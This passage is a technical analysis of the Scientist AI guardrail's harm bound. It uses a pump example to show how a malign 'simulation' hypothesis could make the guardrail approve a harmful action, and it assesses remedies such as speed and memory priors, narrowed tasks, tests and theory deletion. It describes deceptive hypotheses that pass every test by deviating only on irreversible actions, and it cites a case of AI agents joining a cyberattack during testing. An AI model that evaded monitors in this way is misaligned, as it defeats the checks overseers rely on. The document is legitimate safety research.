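The point about computation is better. The network has to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and it will do this badly for theories that require a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues compare this to chemistry, where quantum physics is the more exact theory but its calculations are infeasible for large molecules. A network with limited resources would therefore give more weight to chemical approximations. This effect should be far stronger for a hypothesis that requires simulating another universe.

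But this protection weakens as computing power grows. According to the 2025 paper, a major advantage of the Scientist AI is that it becomes more accurate and safer with more computation, because its answers approach the exact posterior. The exact posterior contains no penalty for theories that take a lot of computation to run. If limited computation keeps the weight on S low, a larger network could give S more weight and approve the pump. In the terms of the 2026 paper, the smaller network's low weight on S would be an error, and further training would be meant to remove it.

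The 2025 paper does mention worst cases. Its short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail that estimates probabilistic bounds on the worst outcomes of a request. Its long-term guardrail can also reject an action that breaks a safety rule under any plausible reading of the rule. This takes the worst case over readings of the rule, whereas the main harm bound that Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 takes the worst case over theories. T and S agree on what a burst is but disagree about whether one will happen, and the long-term design handles that kind of disagreement by averaging over the theories.

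The 2025 paper also proposes asking about a hypothetical world in which nobody acts on the answer, for instance because the system deletes it at once. This is a sensible way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, but it doesn't remove the simulators' incentive to mislead if the operators act on answers to hypothetical questions. The simulators then have a reason to make the pump hold in the hypothetical world as well, even though they gain nothing from misleading anyone there.

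Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, restate the Scientist AI design but do not address whether P_n recognises real hazards. They make the Predictor only one of several safeguards, along with restricted permissions, independent verifiers, separate monitoring and human approval. They cite a series of incidents, including one in which about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In the pump example, a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure would work the same way whatever weight S had, but a second verifier that also approximated P_n would approve the same burst.

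## Which changes would protect the certificate?

A relief valve protects the pump whatever the posterior is, but it doesn't make the certificate more reliable. To make it more reliable, developers would have to change the prior, narrow the guardrail's task, test the theories against each other before acting, or delete the suspicious ones. Most of these remedies are meant to improve the true theory's odds against the simulation hypotheses. But the theorem behind the main harm bound depends on the true theory's prior, P(i*), which doesn't always rise when those odds improve.

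### How many bits would be enough?

In the pump example, the simulation hypothesis S starts with 10,000 times the weight of the true theory T. Each bit of penalty halves a theory's weight, so a penalty of about 13.3 bits on S makes the two weights equal, though smaller penalties also help. In the table, the threshold stays at 5% and the failure probability δ at 1%.

| Penalty on S | Odds of S to T | Posterior average | Cutoff needed, from the priors | Cutoff needed, from today's posteriors |
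|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 to 1 | 0.11% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 bits | 625 to 1 | 0.24% | 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 bits | 10 to 1 | 8.4% | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 13.3 bits | 1 to 1 | 45% | 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 |

With a 4-bit penalty on S, a guardrail with a cutoff α of 10⁻³ keeps T in its plausible set and blocks the action. With a 10-bit penalty, even the posterior average blocks it. But the cutoff that the theorem requires hardly changes. It has to be below δ · P(i*), and penalizing S raises P(i*) only by freeing weight for the other theories. S had 1% of the prior, so T's prior rises by about 1%. Nearly all the rest of the prior belongs to theories that the data have since refuted.

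Developers can benefit from the better odds by treating today's posterior as a new prior, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggested for imitation learning. T then starts at 0.5 instead of 10⁻⁶, and any cutoff below 0.005 is low enough from then on. The developers still need reason to believe that the true theory has that much posterior probability.

### Charging for computation

A speed prior charges for the running time that the universal prior ignores. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, adapt an earlier proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their version gives a string of data x the weight

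S_Kt(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs p that output x, |p| is a program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs one bit. The simulation hypothesis S would therefore have to run 10,000 times as long as T for the odds to fall to one. If malign hypotheses started 100 bits ahead, they would have to run about 10³⁰ times as long.

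The penalty also lowers the prior of the true theory, T. Suppose T loses 20 bits and S loses 33.3, while the refuted theories were all quick to compute and lose nothing. The odds between T and S are now even, but T's prior has fallen to about 10⁻¹². For the theorem to apply, a cutoff based on the priors must now be below about 10⁻¹⁴, a million times lower than before.

Penalizing running time also creates a problem because running time grows with the data. If T takes n³ steps to produce n observations and an equally accurate imitation takes n², T loses a factor of n relative to the imitation, which is 20 bits after a million observations. Filan and colleagues prove that for a sequence a program can produce, only the fastest programs contribute in the long run. The harm bound needs fixed priors, so a penalty that keeps growing removes the lower bound on T's posterior. Developers could restore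 that bound by setting every theory's penalty in advance, for instance from its running time over a fixed number of observations.

The speed prior still predicts well if the truth is quick to compute. On a deterministic sequence that takes polynomial time to produce, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically with the length of the data, whereas under the universal prior it stays below a fixed limit. The proofs don't cover truths that take longer to compute. The speed prior is also impractical to compute. Filan and colleagues give a doubly exponential-time method and prove that polynomial time is not enough.

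Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that a speed prior would work at all. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor describes a "zoo Earth", a real planet that aliens have arranged to resemble ours so that they can interfere when somebody there makes an important prediction. A theory on which we live in such a zoo can contain abstract reasoning about how likely Earth is to be in one, without computing the aliens' galaxy. Such reasoning can be short to write down and quick to run.

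For the pump, S could use the same equations as T for the daily readings and add some reasoning about what simulators would want. If that reasoning took as long as everything else combined, it would double the running time and add a penalty of one bit, out of the 13.3 needed.

A commenter on Taylor's post argued that the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would send. That is a fair concern for long messages, where every word matters. But S only needs to guess that the simulators want somebody to run the pump, so Taylor's objection seems right for yes-or-no decisions.

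A heavier penalty on computation might succeed where the speed prior fails, but it would penalize the true theory T at the same rate. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. In such a network, every step of computation has its own parameters, and training has to set each one correctly, so the penalty grows with every extra step of reasoning and not just with each doubling. Networks that reuse parameters don't have this protection. For example, a large enough convolutional network could simulate Conway's Game of Life. If T takes a million steps at one bit each, its penalty is a million bits, and no usable cutoff would keep it in the plausible set.

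### Charging for memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) penalises hypotheses for the memory they use instead of the time they take. The paper's AI system works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises its reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode. The system therefore gains nothing from influencing the outside world, because it can do so only after the operator has given out all the rewards for that episode.

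The system might still adopt a false theory on which its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory location, perhaps after someone outside has tampered with it. To make such theories unlikely, the prior multiplies a theory's weight by β, a number below 1, for every memory cell the theory uses during an episode. Memory used between episodes is not penalized. An accurate theory only has to model events in the room while the door is shut, and Cohen and colleagues assume that an accurate theory in which outside events affect the reward needs more cells than the true theory. They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the system eventually uses only harmless theories approaches one.

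With β at 0.01, using two extra cells would cancel S's initial advantage. But the agents in S could plan between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized, and carry a short instruction into the next episode. The penalty also applies to T's cells. If β is one half and T needs 1,000 cells, P(i*) is at most 2^−1000, and the harm bound needs a cutoff below about 10⁻³⁰³.

Cohen and colleagues can accept such a low prior because their theorem applies in the limit, after the data have ruled out the inaccurate theories that use less memory. A guardrail has to work long before then. The later version of their paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still makes only informal claims about the system's behaviour before the limit. A little evidence supports the memory assumption. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory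 use rose with the size of the environment.

### Giving the bridge rule its own budget

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy proposed penalizing one part of a theory for its length and another for its computation. A random program, more likely to be short than long, supplies the physics. A random finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, then reads the predictor's data off the program's output. This automaton is the "bridge rule", the part of a theory that connects a world to the predictor's observations. Its number of states comes from a distribution with a very large average, so complicated bridge rules receive little penalty as long as they are easy to compute.

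In the toy count of program lengths, the simulation hypothesis was 20 bits shorter than ordinary physics only because it needed fewer bits to locate the data. If the automaton locates the data instead, each hypothesis is left with 400 bits of physics and the odds are even.

Christiano objected that a theory could describe a giant universe that runs every possible computation, then let the bridge rule pick out the useful one with no complexity penalty. Kosoy replied that picking it out would carry a larger penalty than before. Selecting a program of n bits takes about n particular states, and a random automaton with m states contains them with a probability of roughly m^(−n). For n = 100 and m = 1,000, that is 10⁻³⁰⁰, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ for writing the program out directly.

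This closes Christiano's loophole, but the same estimate seems to apply to honest bridge rules. Suppose reading the real gauge takes 100 particular states and reading the agents' broadcast takes 90. The simulation hypothesis then keeps a 1,000¹⁰-fold advantage, or about 100 bits. Kosoy presented the prior as a sketch and hoped to prove that two agents with this prior, in the same universe and with similar information, would reach similar posteriors.

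### Priors over worlds

An ordinary theory needs a bridge rule because it has to produce the readings of one particular gauge. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes this requirement. Its theories describe a world together with the outputs of programs, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which programs that world runs. The predictor knows its own source code. It is located wherever the world runs that code, and its observations are the inputs the code receives there.

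No theory then needs extra bits to locate the data, so the agents in S gain nothing by making their broadcast easy to find. Unlike a penalty on S, this also raises P(i*). In the toy count, ordinary physics drops from 700 bits to 400, which multiplies its weight by about 10⁹⁰. Even so, with δ at 1%, the cutoff would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹²³ until the data had refuted most of the rivals. Kosoy and Appel expect malign theories to remain possible but no longer overwhelmingly likely, so methods that act only when plausible theories agree should be able to handle them.

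Kosoy and Appel's framework does not work with ordinary probabilities, though. Whether the universe runs a program is a meaningful question only if the predictor can be uncertain about the program's output without assigning probabilities to it. With ordinary Bayesian theories, the bridge transform implies that more or less every program is always running, so Kosoy and Appel represent beliefs as sets of distributions. The proof of the harm bound tracks a single posterior updated by Bayes' rule, so someone would have to prove a new version for sets of distributions. Kosoy and Appel also left a natural simplicity prior for their theories, and any guarantee about how fast the system learns, to later work.

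The framework also restricts what can count as harm. Under its "monotonicity principle", running fewer computations can never make an outcome better. The destruction of everything is therefore the worst possible outcome, and creating a separate world full of suffering can't make things worse. Kosoy regards this clash with human preferences as the main objection to the framework, although, according to a later note in the post, there seem to be ways to avoid the principle. A guardrail built on the original version could not treat a life of pain as worse than no life.

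A prior over worlds also doesn't address Taylor's other worry. Alien civilisations could build many predictors, give them the same data as ours and then choose what data they see next. If these predictors outnumber ordinary ones by 10,000 to one, and the prior treats each as equally likely to be ours, it again favours the hypothesis that ours is one of the aliens'. One could weight each predictor by how much of the universe its answers affect, since a predictor on a planet in an alien zoo affects little. But the developers would then need to know beforehand which parts of the universe matter, and the aliens could give their zoos access to a region that the weighting overrates. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about finding a good enough weighting.

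One commenter on Taylor's post suggested a smaller change that keeps ordinary Bayesian inference. Theories could use the predictor's source code while adding little to their length, so "find the place where this code runs" would become a short bridge rule. This would help T, but the rule would also pick out simulated copies of the code just as easily.

Christiano preferred not to depend on finding the right prior. If agents in a theory notice a flaw in the prior, for example that it ignores how much some decisions matter, the predictor should be able to notice it too and correct for it. Christiano calls this epistemic competitiveness. It could cover flaws that no developer has thought of, but he and Kosoy did not find an algorithm for it in their discussion.

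### Narrowing the task

For a pump, engineers could write down 1,000 sets of equations for how it might fail, none of which can represent agents. With equal priors, P(i*) is 0.001, so any cutoff below 10⁻⁵ is low enough for a bound with a 1% failure probability. A computer can check all 1,000 theories, so it won't miss the dangerous one. If the engineers have left out the true theory, no cutoff helps. Using a fixed list is probably the most practical remedy for a well-understood machine, but it doesn't extend to an AI agent that might do almost anything.

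Developers could instead shorten the period the guardrail has to forecast. If every forecast covers only the next ten minutes, the agents in S can't hide a falsehood in a prediction that nobody will check for years. They can still use a single ten-minute forecast to burst the pump, and the guarantee doesn't cover harm that appears later.

A commenter on Taylor's post proposed a flexible version for a system that learns a person's goals by observation. The system would heavily discount any future period about which its theories disagree, and pursue only what serves the person's goals while the theories agree. The commenter expected attackers to delay deviating, since deviating early would expose them, so the near future should usually be safe to plan for.

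Randomly ordered data would prevent a theory's deviations from being timed by date. One way to get such data, described by Bengio and colleagues, is to run the same policy many times and draw single steps at random from the recordings. If S deviates from T on one record in a thousand, the chance that 10,000 random draws contain none of those records is about one in 22,000, but the chance rises to 99% if S deviates on only one record in a million.

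Shuffling the records hides their dates but not their content, so S could still match T on every record except those made at full pressure. Such an S defines a single fixed distribution, which satisfies the independence assumption. Random draws can distinguish it from T only if the recordings include runs at full pressure, and somebody would have to perform the dangerous action to produce those. Without them, T and S give the observations identical probabilities, and the theorem for independent data doesn't apply. The guardrail also changes the policy as soon as it blocks something, so later observations don't come from the distribution the developers sampled.

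### Testing disagreements before acting

Before anybody runs the pump at full pressure, an engineer could scan the casing. Suppose the scan shows a crack with probability 99% under T and 1% under S. One positive scan divides the odds in favour of S by 99, and a second independent one brings them to about even. The scans don't change the priors, but they lower the odds of S before it can lead to damage, and two positive scans lower them as much as a 13-bit penalty would. Kosoy and Appel suggest a similar assumption for future theorems about their own framework, that some experiment reveals the true theory at little loss.

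The guardrail can only order such a test if both theories are in the plausible set. With a cutoff of 10⁻³, the set contains only S, so there is no disagreement to test. The tests are also actions, and another plausible theory may predict that the scan itself will cause harm.

A more serious limit is that the agents in S could imitate the scan as well. After tests with results z₁, z₂ and so on, the odds are

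P(S | D) / P(T | D) = [P(S) / P(T)] · Π_k P_S(z_k | z_1, …, z_{k−1}) / P_T(z_k | z_1, …, z_{k−1}).

If the agents deviate only when an action is irreversible, every harmless test has the same probabilities under both theories. Each factor in the product is then 1, and after a thousand tests the odds are still 10,000 to one. The agents have every reason to behave this way, since a false scan would reduce their weight and gain them nothing. S would then predict that a visibly cracked pump will hold at full pressure. An engineer might find that absurd, but S loses no weight for it under Bayes' rule until somebody runs the pump.

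Developers can sometimes make the irreversible action harmless. Suppose they plan to run 100 identical pumps at full pressure in random order, 99 of them in empty halls, and no one can tell from the records which one has people nearby. A version of S that deviates on one particular run has a 1% chance of hitting the pump with people nearby. If a version deviates on every run, each burst divides its odds against T by 900, as before, so two bursts in empty halls lower them from 10,000 to about 0.012 and give T almost 99% of the posterior.

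This change works only if it hides every difference between the tests and the real case. If only the real case's records mention staff on site, for example, the agents can deviate on that run alone. The change is also impractical for disasters such as dam failures, because testing would mean bursting many real dams.

### Deleting theories by inspection

Even if S can pass every test that is practical to run, a person might still recognise it. Reviewers could go through the theories, perhaps using readable explanations like those of the Scientist AI, and delete any in which agents produce the predictor's data to influence its users. Deleting S would leave T with the whole posterior and raise the posterior average to 90%.

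Reviewers can remove false theories even after the data have arrived. Adding a theory in hindsight breaks the proof of the harm bound, but removing a false one only raises the true theory's share of the posterior, so the floor on that share still holds. If reviewers remove the true theory, its weight becomes zero, and no cutoff or amount of data can restore it. With a 5% chance of that mistake and δ at 1%, the certificate's chance of failing can be as high as about 6%. Only the 1% comes from a theorem, so the 6% figure depends on someone's judgment of how reliable the reviewers are.

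A true theory could easily look suspicious. Some text on the internet comes from people who want to influence AI systems, and an accurate theory of that text has to include them. Engineers might also test the guardrail on a simulated pump, and then the correct theory is that somebody is running a simulation.

The reviewers could also miss disguised versions of S. To bring odds of 10,000 to one down to even, they have to find versions that together hold 99.99% of S's weight. If malign hypotheses are 100 bits ahead, the reviewers can miss no more than about one part in 10³⁰ of the malign weight.

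Lowering a suspicious theory's weight is safer for the certificate than deleting the theory. A penalty of 13.3 bits would bring S level with T, provided that T was not penalised too. If the reviewers wrongly penalised T as well, its prior would fall to about 10⁻¹⁰ and the theorem would need a cutoff below 10⁻¹². The guardrail would then be slower and more cautious, but the harm bound would still hold.
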